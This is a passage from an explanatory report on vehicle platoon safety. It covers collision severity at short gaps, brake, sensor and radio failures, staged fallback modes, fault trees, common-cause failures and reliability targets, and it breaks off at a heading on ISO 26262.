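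Counting only each car's first forward collision probably also favours platoons, as he acknowledged. Cars close together are more likely to hit each other repeatedly, and the model excludes the second and third impacts. It also leaves out injuries from being struck from behind, which are much rarer and milder.

Hitchcock's analysis also omits air resistance. A car in the middle of a platoon is sheltered from the wind, so it slows a little less than an exposed car under the same braking force. He did not expect this to change his results by orders of magnitude. But the advantage on dry roads is only twofold, and a modest error in any of these assumptions could remove much of it.

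Godbole and Lygeros counted every collision in their simulations of hard braking, which avoids one of these problems. They also recorded how hard the cars hit, and treated impacts of up to 3 m/s as acceptable. These are their results for platoons of five cars at 25 m/s.

| Gap | Collisions per car | Fastest impact | Probability of an impact above 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1.13 | 5.1 m/s | 1% |
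| 2 m | 0.78 | 7.0 m/s | 11% |
| 3 m | 0.53 | 8.6 m/s | 21% |
| 5 m | 0.27 | 7.7 m/s | 51% |

The pattern supports Shladover. Reducing the gap from 5 m to 1 m quadruples the number of collisions per car but nearly eliminates the hard ones. Most of this benefit is lost once the gap reaches 3 m. At the distances the San Diego and SARTRE platoons kept, the two-car example gives impacts of 4.1 to 5.2 m/s, well above the 3 m/s limit. Godbole and Lygeros themselves thought that running platoons reliably at 1 m might be a major technical challenge.

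Platoons of two or three cars collided mostly below 3 m/s, but harder impacts were substantially more likely with five or seven cars. Hitchcock's model suggests one reason longer platoons did worse. Casualties tended to peak in the second and third cars behind the failure, because those cars ran into the combined mass of two or three cars that had already collided. A car's delta-V is half the impact speed if it hits one car of equal mass, two-thirds if it hits two locked together, and three-quarters if it hits three.

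The severity of collisions also depended on how the bumpers behaved. Godbole and Lygeros first assumed that cars bounced apart without losing energy. When they instead assumed that cars bounced less in faster impacts, the probability of an impact above 3 m/s at 1 m gaps fell from 1.2% to 0.1% or less, although the cars touched more often. Replacing their optimistic range of braking ability with the pessimistic one raised the probability to 7%.

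### Could better brakes do the same job?

Tsao and Hall (1997), in *Safety and Efficiency Tradeoff Analysis for Automated Highway System*, asked whether a highway could carry as much traffic if cars drove separately and braked harder instead of travelling in platoons. They compared single cars 7 m apart with platoons of five that had 1 m gaps between cars and 31 m between platoons. Either arrangement would carry about 6,000 cars an hour, allowing for lane changes.

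In their model, two cars are travelling at 25 m/s when the one in front fails and slows at an average of 5 m/s², with a standard deviation of 1 m/s². The follower starts braking 0.1 seconds later. Tsao and Hall varied how hard the follower braked and calculated the probability of a first collision, counting an impact below about 3.5 m/s as safe. In the table below, the standard deviation of the follower's braking is 0.5 m/s². The last column is the separate cars' probability of a harder impact divided by the platoon's probability of any collision.

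| Follower's average braking | Platoon: any collision | Platoon: above 3.5 m/s | Separate: any collision | Separate: above 3.5 m/s | Share of platoon collisions that must turn serious to cancel its advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 47% | 0.2% | 41% | 25% | About half |
| 6 m/s² | 20% | 0% | 10% | 6% | 29% |
| 7 m/s² | 5% | 0% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14% |
| 8 m/s² | 0.5% | 0% | 0.03% | 0.02% | 4% |

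When the follower brakes no harder than the failed car, platoons look clearly better. As the follower's brakes improve, separate cars avoid almost all collisions, and platoons remain better only if very few light impacts lead to anything worse. With braking of 8 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s², the probability of a collision between separate cars fell to about 2 in 100,000, less than a hundredth of the probability for the platoon.

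Tsao and Hall had no data on how hard a failed car would brake. Hitchcock's failed car brakes as hard as its tyres allow, which on a dry road would be well above 5 m/s². This assumption matters less than it might seem, because if the failed car slowed at 8 m/s², a follower 7 m behind would still avoid it by braking at about 7.2 m/s². Separate cars do need brakes that all perform within about 10% of one another, but Hitchcock expected a third of cars to fall short of the normal range on a wet road.

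The two studies therefore disagree mainly about which cars would be allowed into the lane. If every car's brakes could be shown to be good, there would be little reason to accept any collisions. Godbole and Lygeros's calculation that a lane of single cars could carry about 5,000 an hour without collisions supports this. If brakes vary widely, very short gaps are more useful, but the impacts inside the platoon also become harder.

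Carbaugh, Godbole and Sengupta compared automated with manual driving in *Safety and capacity analysis of automated and manual highway systems* (1998). They used probability distributions for drivers, vehicles and road conditions to calculate how likely the first rear-end crash is after hard braking, and how severe. They concluded that automated driving was safer than even the most alert manual driving at similar speeds and capacities. They also examined how safety declines as capacity rises in four automated designs, which differed in the information available to each car and in how the cars were spaced.

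That result favours automation but gives weaker support for very short gaps. At the capacity of today's roads, automated cars can keep ordinary distances and still benefit from their faster response. A study of the first crash also leaves out the later collisions in a chain, which are the main worry in a platoon.

### What happens to steering after a light impact?

All these calculations assume that the cars stay in line after they touch, which Tsao and Hall doubted was a safe assumption. A light impact might make a car skid, spin or sway into another lane, or might damage its sensors. On the San Diego cars, the magnetometers used for lane-keeping were under the bumpers, where another car would strike.

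Chan (1997), in *Collision Analysis of Vehicle Following Operations by Two-Dimensional Simulation Model*, tested the first possibility with a program that accident investigators use to reconstruct crashes. Two cars travelled at 105 km/h, the leader braked at 0.7g, and neither car steered. Chan varied the gap from 1 m to 10 m and placed the follower 0.15 m to 0.75 m to the left of the leader's centre line. This test is harsher than the earlier example because the follower did not brake. The follower hits the leader at about 3.7 m/s from a gap of 1 m and 8.3 m/s from 5 m.

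Chan counted a car as having left its lane once its centre had moved at least 0.9 m sideways. In most cases this happened within one to three seconds of the impact, and the shortest time was 0.7 seconds. Cars generally left the lane sooner when the gap was longer or when they were less well aligned. With a gap of 5 m or more, a small car struck from behind by a large one could spin through 270 degrees. Chan therefore concluded that small gaps help to keep cars on course, provided the cars are also well aligned.

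Good lane-keeping would remove part of the risk. If two cars each stayed within about 8 cm of the lane centre, as the San Diego cars did, they would be at most about 15 cm out of line, the smallest offset that Chan tried. The 8 cm figure is for steady driving, though, and a car that has just been hit may not hold its position as well.

In later simulations, both cars steered to stay in their lane, starting half a second after the first impact. Chan (1998), in *Studies of Collisions in Vehicle Following Operations by Two-dimensional Simulation*, reports that this worked for a 1,000 kg car followed by a 1,928 kg car, with a starting gap of 5 m and an offset of 0.3 m. The cars kept touching, but each impact was gentler than the last. In another test, the follower tried to change lane before the first contact but still clipped the corner of the leader, though more lightly than in the other manoeuvres.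 If the follower could brake, late braking slowed the two cars more than steering did.

Chan chose the steering inputs by trial and error, knowing how each collision would unfold, and assumed that the steering still worked. A real controller would have to react to each collision as it happened. Chan later added a feedback controller in *Studies of Collisions and Control Strategies in Vehicle Following Operations*, and judged that steering could stabilise cars after an impact. Full braking makes this harder, because a car with locked wheels cannot steer properly.

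This evidence is encouraging for a pair of cars, but the program used in the 1997 and 1998 studies could not handle more than two. A car in the middle of a platoon may be pushed from behind while it presses against the car in front, perhaps with a different offset at each end. If it leaves its lane at 90 km/h, it may hit traffic not involved in the original failure. Godbole and Lygeros thought that a car swerving into a neighbouring platoon would probably cause a far worse accident than one swerving among single cars, although the long gaps between platoons would make a collision less likely.

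The light impacts of a platoon could therefore turn serious in ways that none of the casualty figures include. By Tsao and Hall's calculation, the benefit would be cancelled if only 4% of light impacts turned serious when the cars had excellent brakes, or if about half did when followers braked no harder than the failed car. Chan's simulations show how a light impact could turn serious, but they don't estimate how often it would.

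### Vehicles of very different mass

The delta-V figures for equal cars do not apply to platoons that include trucks. When two vehicles collide and move on together, the lighter one changes speed more. A 1.5-tonne car that hits the back of a 40-tonne truck has a delta-V of 96% of the impact speed, nearly double the share in a collision with a car of equal mass.

At a 6 m gap, with the braking figures used earlier, the car's delta-V would be 4.8 m/s instead of 2.5 m/s. By Hitchcock's formula, the chance of a moderate injury or worse would rise from 3% to 9%. On the near side of the peak, the longest gap that keeps the car below Hitchcock's threshold for death would shrink from 10.6 m to about 2.7 m. SARTRE's cars followed trucks at longer gaps than this. A car can usually brake harder than a truck, which makes this collision less likely, but worn tyres or a late warning could still cause it.

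When the truck is behind, its weaker brakes make a collision more likely. The truck then hits the car from the rear, which tends to injure the people in the car less, but the car may not be able to stop the truck. In Chan's simulations, the leading car braked at 0.7g and the follower had no brakes. The pair slowed at 0.46g when the heavier car was in front and at 0.25g when it was behind. By the same reasoning, if a 1.5-tonne car braked at 0.7g in front of a 40-tonne truck without brakes, the pair would slow at about 0.025g. From 90 km/h, they would travel more than a kilometre before stopping if nothing else slowed them.

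Neither Chan nor Godbole and Lygeros simulated a truck. Chan's heavier car weighed less than two tonnes, and Godbole and Lygeros gave every car a mass of 1.5 tonnes. Their support for very short gaps therefore applies only to platoons of cars.

### When the leader hits something solid

A close follower hits the leader less hard because the leader takes time to slow down. If the leader hits a bridge support at 30 m/s and slows at 10g, a follower 1 m behind hits it 0.14 seconds later, before the follower's brakes have acted, at an impact speed of 14 m/s (50 km/h). A follower 6 m behind hits it at about 29 m/s, almost its full travelling speed.

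The shorter gap still halves the speed of the first contact, but the collision is no longer light. The leader is still moving at 16 m/s when the nearer follower strikes it, and both cars then lose the rest of their speed against the obstacle. The obstacle also stops the follower from pushing the leader forward, so the follower's total change in speed is far more than half the impact speed.

Hitchcock's casualty figures leave out crashes with fixed objects or with traffic in other lanes. He assumed that a fence between lanes, or steering that still worked after a collision, would prevent them. SARTRE was meant for unmodified motorways, which would have no such fence.

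## What can fail in a platoon, and how does one failure spread?

Cars in a platoon can have the same faults as any other car, in their brakes, tyres, sensors and software. They also depend on other drivers staying out of the gaps and on radio messages, which may arrive late, contain false data or not arrive at all. The worst failures are those that the cars behind detect too late or that affect several cars at once.

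### Brakes and tyres

A car whose brakes will not apply is mainly a danger to the car ahead. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s with a 6 m gap, the leader brakes at 8 m/s² and the follower has no brakes. The follower hits the leader after 1.2 seconds, with an impact speed of 9.8 m/s. A third car behind them with working brakes is in less danger. If it acts on the leader's warning, it has slowed to about 21 m/s by the time of the collision, while the two cars that collided move on together at about 25 m/s.

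A car that detects a fault in time can warn the others. *Characterization of Transient Communication Outages into States to Enable Autonomous Fault Tolerance in Vehicle Platooning* (Hasan, Girs and Uhlemann) describes a proposal by Murthy and Masrur for platoons going downhill. A vehicle that cannot brake at its assigned rate sends distress messages, and the others adapt their braking to it. The method may fail if too many messages are lost, and it needs enough road for a longer stop.

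Brakes that lock on endanger the cars behind, and Hitchcock's casualty figures are for this failure. The radio system can increase the danger if its designers assumed that only the leader would start to brake. Laghbi and Thomas (2025), in *Including Follower Dynamics in Beaconing for Platooning Safety*, simulated platoons of 15 vehicles travelling at 100 km/h with 5 m gaps. The first follower braked to a standstill at 6 m/s² while the leader carried on. Every run with the original radio scheme ended in a crash, and so did every run in which the follower only slowed to 80 km/h.

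Two features of that scheme probably explain the crashes. To save radio capacity, the vehicles sent messages only every 0.4 seconds while the leader held a steady speed, and at 100 km/h a vehicle covers 11 m in that time. Each follower's controller also combined data from the leader and the vehicle ahead. The vehicles behind the braking one received conflicting data because the leader was still reporting a steady speed.

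Laghbi and Thomas added a message that lets a follower signal the leader to brake too. With it, no run ended in a crash. After the emergency stop, the smallest gap stayed above 4 m in light traffic but fell to about 2 m in some runs in heavy traffic, when more vehicles shared the radio channel. The braking vehicle's radio worked throughout, but in a car with a serious electrical fault it may fail.

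A burst tyre reduces grip and pulls the car to one side. The car can no longer brake as hard as its neighbours are programmed to allow for, and it may swerve out of the lane. It may also drop pieces of rubber, which a follower 6 m behind reaches almost at once. Whether the swerve spreads depends on how the other cars steer. The San Diego cars followed magnets in the road, so a follower would have stayed in its lane, but a follower that copies the path of the car ahead may swerve too.

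### Sensors and software

Glare, rain or dirt can blind a sensor, but the car may be able to detect that data are missing. A plausible but wrong reading is harder to detect. If a radar overstates the distance by 2 m, the controller will close a 6 m gap to 4 m while its data show nothing unusual. If the sensor reports an obstacle that isn't there, the car may brake hard, which affects the cars behind in the same way as brakes that lock on.

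Followers also see the road poorly because the vehicle ahead blocks their view. They rely on the leader to detect obstacles, so a sensor or driver error in the lead vehicle affects the whole platoon.

Comparing a sensor reading with radio data can reveal an error, but with only two sources the computer cannot determine which is wrong. In *Hazard Analysis of Concept Heavy-Truck Platooning Systems*, a study for the US road safety regulator, Polinori, Rice and Monfalcone (2021) recommend that the platoon disengage when its data conflict. Disengaging avoids acting on bad data, but it returns control to a driver at short notice.

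A software fault can produce the wrong command even when all the car's hardware is working. The car may brake too weakly, brake too hard or accelerate towards the car ahead. One defence is a separate check that doesn't depend on how the main program works and looks for behaviour that makes no sense. For example, Polinori and colleagues propose disengaging the platoon if a follower accelerates harder than the leader, unless it is catching up to restore its normal distance.

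### Drivers who cut in

A car can barely fit into a 6 m gap between platoon vehicles, but a motorcycle fits easily. In a 15 m gap, a 5 m car that moves into the middle leaves 5 m at each end. The platoon vehicle behind still receives the platoon's messages, but they no longer describe the vehicle directly ahead. If the vehicle that cut in has no compatible radio, the one behind must track it with its own sensors.

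Suppose the newcomer then brakes at 8 m/s² from 30 m/s. A follower with equally good brakes that starts braking half a second later needs a gap of 15 m, three times what it has. Polinori and colleagues say one reason people cut in is that they don't recognise the vehicles as a platoon, and suggest marking it with a visible light and using sensors to monitor its sides.

### One radio outage, step by step

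Radio outages are usually brief. *PlatoonSAFE*, by Hasan, Gorospe and colleagues, attributes them to distance, obstructions, reflected signals and vehicles waiting for their turn on a busy channel. Vehicles in the same platoon may have different outages, and the last vehicle is the most likely to lose contact with the leader because it is furthest away.

Long platoons also have more links that can fail. If every car must receive messages from every other, a platoon of 5 has 20 one-way links and a platoon of 20 has 380. Suppose each link has a 99.9% chance of delivering a message on time, independently of the others. The chance that all of them do so is then 98% in the short platoon and 68% in the long one. Ninh Thi-Thanh, Tran and Müllner, in *Probabilistic Communication in Car Platoons*, found the same pattern with a more detailed model of signal strength and interference. Their system worked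 with up to ten vehicles, but its reliability fell in longer platoons.

For example, three cars might be travelling at 30 m/s with 6 m gaps, each sending ten messages a second, when the third car stops receiving messages. At first its computer keeps using the last data it received, because losing one message is common. After three missed messages, it treats the link as lost, by which time the car has travelled 9 m.

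The third car now relies on its radar, so it can respond to the leader's braking only once the second car slows. The table shows what happens if the second car brakes at 8 m/s² and the third car brakes equally hard after a delay.

| Delay before the third car brakes | Result with a 6 m gap | Gap needed to avoid contact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 s (radio working) | No contact | 4.5 m |
| 0.5 s | Impact at 4 m/s | 15 m |
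| 1 s | Impact at 8 m/s | 30 m |
| 1.5 s | Impact at 9.8 m/s, before the brakes act | 45 m |

The third car must therefore drop back. If it slowed at 1 m/s² and then sped up again at the same rate, widening its gap from 6 m to 36 m would take about 11 seconds, and for most of that time it would still be too close to stop safely using radar alone. If every following car in a platoon of five widened its gap by 30 m at once, the last car would have to drop back 120 m, which would take about 22 seconds at the same rates.

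### Falling back in stages

Most communication outages end within moments, so breaking up the platoon at the first missed message would cause a lot of unnecessary braking. The alternative is graceful degradation, which means falling back to a safer mode in stages and returning to normal as the fault clears. In their study of communication outages, Hasan and colleagues propose five stages. Each vehicle monitors its links to the leader and to the vehicle ahead, and rates them as good, fair or poor.

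| Mode | Link to vehicle ahead | Link to leader | Spacing | Gap at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platoon | Good | Good | Fixed distance | 5 m |
| Platoon with a wider gap | Good | Fair | Fixed distance | Slightly over 5 m |
| Cooperative adaptive cruise control | Good | Poor | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| Cooperative adaptive cruise control with a wider gap | Fair | Any | Over 0.5 s | Over 15 m |
| Adaptive cruise control | Poor | Any | 1.2 s | 36 m |

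The ratings depend on how many messages in a row a vehicle has missed, because an average would hide the most dangerous cases. If a link carries ten messages a second and delivers 90% of them, it might lose every tenth message, which hardly matters, or it might lose every message for one full second in every ten.

Vehicles change mode individually, so the second vehicle may be 5 m behind the leader while the last one is using only its radar. This arrangement keeps most of the fuel saving, but a vehicle that drops back increases the distance between the leader and the vehicles behind it, which may weaken their links to the leader. Wider gaps also attract drivers who want to cut in.

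Even the last mode does not guarantee a safe emergency stop. If both cars can brake equally hard, a gap of 1.2 seconds is enough only if the follower starts braking within 1.2 seconds, but Shladover and colleagues put the delay at 1.5 seconds for a car relying on its own sensors. The follower may still receive an emergency message, because a poor link rarely fails completely.

### When the outage and the emergency coincide

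A staged fallback helps most if the outage comes well before the emergency. If both start together, the follower has a 5 m gap and no warning. This may not be rare, because hard braking can overload the radio channel. Hasan and colleagues point out that several vehicles may broadcast hazard warnings at the same time.

The simplest rule for an emergency is that every vehicle brakes fully as soon as it receives the warning. If the warning reaches the second vehicle but not the third, the second brakes hard in front of the third. Hasan and colleagues instead have the vehicles brake harder when the radio links are good and more gently when they are poor.

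Gentler braking gives vehicles with poor links more time, but the leader needs more room to stop, as it does when the platoon brakes at the pace of the weakest car. Hasan and colleagues concluded from simulations that their fallback modes and braking rule allow a platoon to tolerate temporary outages. Chen and Cetinkaya's vehicles had no such fallback, and some collided even though the leader braked gently.

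### False messages and jamming

A faulty car or an attacker may send false messages. The followers may brake for no reason if they are told that the leader is braking, or close in on the car ahead if they are told that the leader is speeding up.

Digital signatures let a car check that a message came from a recognised vehicle and that nobody has altered it. A time stamp lets the car detect an old message that someone has recorded and resent. The content may still be false, because a recognised vehicle may have a broken sensor or be under an attacker's control. The receiving car therefore also needs to check the message against its own radar and what is physically possible. Polinori and colleagues recommend such a check before a follower obeys the leader, and a second communication channel to verify messages.

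Safety features can create new openings for false messages. Laghbi and Thomas prevented crashes by allowing any follower to stop the leader, but they assumed that no follower was malicious. If the leader obeyed stop messages without checking them, one compromised car could bring it to a halt on a motorway. Checking them too slowly, however, would delay braking too long to prevent a crash.

Jamming drowns out the radio signal, so signatures do not help. To each car it looks like an ordinary outage, but it can affect the whole platoon at once and last much longer. One defence is to add a second link of a different kind. Hasan and colleagues describe a design by Segata and others that combines short-range radio with visible light and the mobile phone network. If every link fails, the cars must fall back on their sensors and widen their gaps. In the US hazard study, the proposed safeguards did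 not reduce some hazards, such as a cyber-attack on a follower's communications, to the lowest rating, according to Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021).

### The US study of truck platoons

The study by Polinori and colleagues gives the fullest public list of what can go wrong in a platoon. They found no earlier published safety analysis of truck platooning. Manufacturers had released little about their designs, so the team invented two typical ones. In the first, two trucks drive together and the follower controls its speed automatically while its driver steers (Level 1). In the second, three trucks drive together and the followers control both speed and steering (Level 2). Every truck has a driver who must stay fully attentive. The platoons are already in formation and cruising on a motorway, so the study leaves out joining and leaving.

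*Hazard Analysis of Concept Heavy Truck Platooning Systems* (Svenson, 2021) gives a final list of 57 hazards, covering equipment failures, the road environment and human factors. Trucking, law-enforcement and engineering bodies commented on the list. *Safety Analysis of Heavy-Duty Truck Platooning Systems* (Pape) gives some less obvious examples of human factors, such as exhaust fumes from close following and too much or too little trust in the other driver.

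The team rated each hazard on three scales from ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure measures how often a vehicle is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. It runs from E1 (less than once a year for most drivers) to E4 (almost every drive).
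- Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult to control).

In practice, adding the three ratings gives the safety level, from A, the least demanding, to D. A total of 7 is A, 8 is B, 9 is C and 10 is D. A total below 7 needs only ordinary quality management. For example, the team rated a car cutting in as S3, E2 and C2, which adds up to 7 and gives level A. They judged that warning lights, sensors, automatic braking and driver training would make this hazard easier to control, so they changed C2 to C1. That reduced the total to 6, below level A.

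Eight hazards stayed at level A or B after the team had applied all its safeguards.

| Remaining hazard | Platoon | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic stops unexpectedly | Both | A |
| Debris on the road | Both | B |
| Leader and followers have different tyre wear | Both | A |
| Leader loses steering control | Two trucks | A |
| Follower loses steering control | Three trucks | A |
| Cyber-attack on a follower's communications | Both | A |
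| Motorcycle cuts in | Both | A |
| Leader swerves to avoid something | Three trucks | B |

The two hazards at level B involve obstacles or sudden steering, and matching the trucks' speeds does little to address either hazard. In the three-truck platoon, the followers steer along the leader's path, so a swerve that is safe for the leader may take them into other traffic.

These levels are judgements, as Polinori and colleagues acknowledge, and some look optimistic. The team rated a follower that fails to make an emergency stop as C2, "normally controllable". The standard's own examples put brake failure at C3, which would have raised this hazard to level A and made it the ninth on the list. Some safeguards also need technology that was not yet in production, and the team did not compare their costs with their benefits.

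The team then drew fault trees for four of the hazards. A fault tree traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it. Calculating the event's probability requires failure rates for each part, which manufacturers keep secret, so the team could only identify the weak points. The two main ones were the automatic collision-prevention system and poorly trained or inattentive drivers. The team considered the collision-prevention system easier to deal with, because engineers can test a machine's limited number of failure modes more thoroughly than a person's possible mistakes.

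### How one failure leads to another

A failure spreads most directly through collisions, because a collision can stop a car faster than its brakes could. A failure can also spread without contact, because each car adjusts its speed using data from other cars. If one car brakes by mistake, the cars behind it brake too, and if one drops back after a radio fault, all the cars behind it must slow down.

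Liu, Somarakis and Motee (2024), in *Risk of Cascading Collisions in Network of Vehicles with Delayed Communication*, calculated how a failure in one pair of vehicles changes the risk in another. In their model, each vehicle corrects its speed and spacing using data that arrive after a delay, while small random disturbances push it about. The gaps vary around a target distance, r, and the variations are related, because the vehicles respond to one another. If one gap has shrunk to d, the expected size of another gap is:

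expected gap = r + ρ × (σ₂/σ₁) × (d − r)

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations (typical spread) of the first and second gaps. The correlation between the gaps, ρ, is positive if they tend to shrink together and negative if one tends to grow as the other shrinks.

Suppose the target gap is 6 m and both gaps have a standard deviation of 2 m. Normally, the second gap has about a 1 in 740 chance of being zero or less at a given moment, which counts as a collision in the model. If the first pair has just collided and ρ is 0.5, the expected second gap falls to 3 m and the chance rises to about 1 in 24. If ρ is −0.5, the expected gap grows to 9 m and a collision becomes much less likely. A failure can therefore make some pairs safer. For instance, a car that drifts too close to the one ahead may leave more room behind it.

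Liu and colleagues measure risk by the average gap in the worst cases, which reflects both how likely a failure is and how bad it would be. In the example with ρ at 0.5, the average gap in the worst 5% of cases falls from 1.9 m to less than zero. They found that when all vehicles face equal disturbances, the correlation depends on the communication delay and on which vehicles exchange data, not on the size of the disturbances. The delay also sets a minimum risk that no arrangement of radio links can remove.

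The model describes a platoon cruising steadily. It has no limit on braking, and vehicles that collide do not push each other. It is more useful for comparing radio networks than for predicting the size of a pile-up.

### When several cars fail together

Liu and colleagues also assume that the disturbances to each vehicle are independent. That is reasonable for gusts of wind or small sensor errors, but a single fault or event can also disable several vehicles, or several backup systems, at once. This is called a common-cause failure.

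Failures with a shared cause can undo most of the benefit of a backup. Suppose a main braking controller and its backup each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given trip. If they fail independently, both fail on one trip in a million. But if 5% of failures come from a cause that affects both, such as a fault in shared software, both fail on about one trip in 20,000.

A platoon is especially exposed to shared failures because its cars meet the same conditions at almost the same moment. At 30 m/s, five cars with 6 m gaps all pass a given point within about 1.5 seconds. If they run identical software that wrongly classifies a bridge's shadow as an obstacle, all five may brake there, each at a slightly different time. A wet patch of road can also reduce braking for every car.

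Interference on a shared radio channel can also make several cars lose data at once. The model by Ninh Thi-Thanh and colleagues assumes that random interference affects each message independently, but real interference may last long enough to block many messages in a row. Even an accurate average loss rate would not reveal that losses were grouped in this way.

The safeguards in the US study have a similar weakness. Of the first 14 hazards listed, the automatic collision-prevention system is a safeguard against six, and a driver who is ready to brake is a safeguard against 13. If the system fails or the driver is not paying attention, several hazards become more dangerous at once, but rating each hazard separately does not show this. In a close platoon, even an attentive driver may react too slowly to help.

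Engineers can reduce common causes of failure by using different kinds of sensor, separately written software and more than one type of radio link. They could also mix makes of car, so one software fault would be less likely to affect the whole platoon. However, the cars' brakes would then probably differ more, so the gaps would have to be longer.

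## Can the rate of catastrophic failure be zero, and how low must it be?

The rate cannot be zero, because every part of a car can fail, and no length of accident-free driving could show that it is zero. How low it must be depends on what people compare it with. Published targets range from one failure of the automatic speed control in 100,000 hours of driving to less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, the limit for airliners.

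### Why zero is out of reach

US rules require airliner designers to assume that any single part will fail during a flight, however unlikely the failure, and to show that the aircraft can still land safely. They must also assume further failures, unless the combination is "extremely improbable". Hitchcock (1992), in *Methods of Analysis of IVHS Safety*, took these rules as a starting point for automated highways. He pointed out that "extremely improbable" does not mean impossible, and that airliners still crash. He expected a statewide automated system to have accidents every month and casualties every year, although far fewer than on ordinary roads.

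Even with perfect software, the rate could not be zero, because a tyre or an engine may fail on a motorway. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) therefore includes a lower limit on an automated car's fatality rate in its calculations. Its illustrative figure is 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, but the real limit is surely much higher. Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, so at the illustrative rate the whole country would have one such death in about 300 years.

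A mathematical proof can't show that the rate is zero either, because it applies to a model of the car. Godbole and Lygeros calculated gaps that guarantee a stop without a collision, but only for cars whose steering works perfectly and whose brakes stay within a stated range. On a real road, either assumption may fail. It is therefore more useful to ask how often a platoon would have a serious crash, how many people each crash would hurt, and whether that is better or worse than the alternative.

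### A small fault tree

Fault trees, which the US truck study used to find weak points, can also give such rates. For example, suppose the car ahead makes an emergency stop and the follower doesn't brake in time. This happens if no warning arrives or if the brakes don't respond. The follower has two links that can carry the warning, a radio and a light signal, and two computers that can apply the brakes. Each of these four parts has a 1 in 1,000 chance of not working when the emergency happens.

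| Event | What must happen | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No warning arrives | Radio and light signal both fail | 1 in a million |
| Brakes don't respond | Main and backup computers both fail | 1 in a million |
| Follower doesn't brake in time | Either of the above | About 2 in a million |

The analyst multiplies the probabilities of faults that must all occur to cause a failure, and adds the probabilities of faults that can each cause it alone (which is accurate as long as they are small). If a car makes one emergency stop in every 1,000 hours, this follower would fail to brake about twice in a billion hours.

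The analysis works backwards from the accident because Hitchcock estimated that tracing every possible fault and combination of faults forwards to its consequences would take centuries, even by computer. Most combinations are harmless, so working backwards from the few dangerous situations is quick. He tried this on two outline designs, one with a single automated lane controlled mainly from the roadside and the other with several lanes and most of the computing in the cars. In both cases the fault trees were short enough to complete, and they revealed some design errors.

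### Three failures before a violent collision

Hitchcock would have preferred to limit casualties per mile, but in 1992 nobody knew how reliable the control systems, sensors and radio links would be, so he counted faults instead. He defined a hazard as a situation in which one more failure could lead to catastrophe, and required that no hazard arise without two independent failures. A violent collision, one with a high delta-V, therefore needs three independent failures at the same place and time.

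He listed five hazards:

- a platoon is too close to the one ahead, or to a stationary object, to stop safely
- a vehicle outside the system's control is an unknown distance in front of a platoon
- the automation releases a car before the driver has accepted control
- the automation releases a car too close to the one ahead, while closing on it quickly, or while braking
- a car under automatic control would not brake if instructed to

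Two of the five are sudden handovers. Hitchcock's rule would make a design unacceptable if one fault could return control to an unready driver, even if the driver usually coped.

The rule doesn't cover collisions between cars in the same platoon, which Hitchcock assumed would cause damage but no casualties, provided that fences kept the wreckage in its lane. A single fault, such as brakes that lock on, can cause such a collision. Leaving these collisions out is defensible at a gap of 1 m, where the cars touch gently. But Hitchcock warned that gaps of 5 to 10 m allow potentially lethal impacts, and the San Diego cars kept a gap of 6.5 m. A platoon like that could satisfy the rule and still injure people after one failure.

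### When the failures share a cause

Counting faults works only if they are independent. Suppose the two links and two computers in the fault tree all run on one power supply, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being out of action, a tenth of the chance for each part it feeds. The chance that the follower doesn't brake in time still rises from 2 in a million to about 102 in a million.

A system that fails catastrophically only when three faults occur together is just as vulnerable to a shared cause. If the faults are independent and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring on a trip, all three occur together on one trip in a billion. If a single event, such as a faulty software update, causes all three on one trip in 100,000, the catastrophe becomes 10,000 times as likely. An equally frequent event that caused only two of the three would still make it about ten times as likely.

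Engineers can fit a second power supply, but other shared causes of failure may be less obvious. To support a claim of one in a billion, they would have to show that no shared cause occurs more often than that, which may be as hard as testing the whole car to the same standard. Very small numbers from a fault tree are therefore doubtful unless the analyst explains how the parts might fail together.

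People can also overlook the same mistake. To make this less likely, Hitchcock recommended that one team design a system and a separate team of equal standing check it. He acknowledged that he did both jobs in his own two examples.

### One failure in 100,000 hours

By 1995 Hitchcock could use his model of casualties per failure to work out how reliable the controls needed to be. His target was for the brakes to lock on in only about 0.1% of vehicles each year, which he also expressed as 100,000 operating hours between failures.

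The two targets, a 0.1% chance of failure a year and one failure in 100,000 hours, agree only if a car spends 100 hours a year under automatic control. Hitchcock assumed that people would drive 7,500 miles a year on automated lanes, or 125 hours at 60 mph (97 km/h), and he seems to have rounded the result. For a commuter who spends 400 hours a year in a platoon, the hourly target allows a 0.4% chance of failure each year, four times the annual target. The requirement is therefore clearer when stated as a rate per hour.

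Hitchcock based the target on the injury rate at the time. He estimated that California's urban motorways had about 4 moderate or worse injuries per 100 million vehicle-miles. A failure every 1,000 years, at 7,500 miles a year, comes to 13.3 failures in the same distance. With his casualty figures for cars travelling at 25 m/s, this one fault would add the following share of the existing injuries:

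| Arrangement | Added injuries, dry road | Added injuries, wet road |
|---|---|---|
| Platoons, 1 m gaps | 2% | 3% |
| Platoons, 4 m gaps | 3% | 12% |
| Adaptive cruise control, 5 m gaps, line of 20 | 9% | 31% |

These shares leave out every other kind of failure. They are also based on the assumption that nobody is hurt by a car that leaves its lane after a light impact.

The target failure rate also affects the choice of gap. Hitchcock concluded that if the brakes locked on ten times as often, arrangements other than platoons would cause more injuries from this fault alone than motorways had from all causes. If the brakes locked on a tenth as often, about once in a million hours, he concluded that the advantage of platoons would become insignificant. Very reliable controls therefore remove much of the safety case for tiny gaps, although the savings in road space and fuel would remain.

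An hourly failure rate is easier to judge as a number of failures per year. If a million cars each drive automatically for 100 hours a year, they total 100 million hours. At one failure in 100,000 hours (10⁻⁵ per hour), they would have 1,000 failures a year, or nearly three a day, and at one in 100 million hours (10⁻⁸ per hour), they would have one a year.

### What ISO 26262 requires

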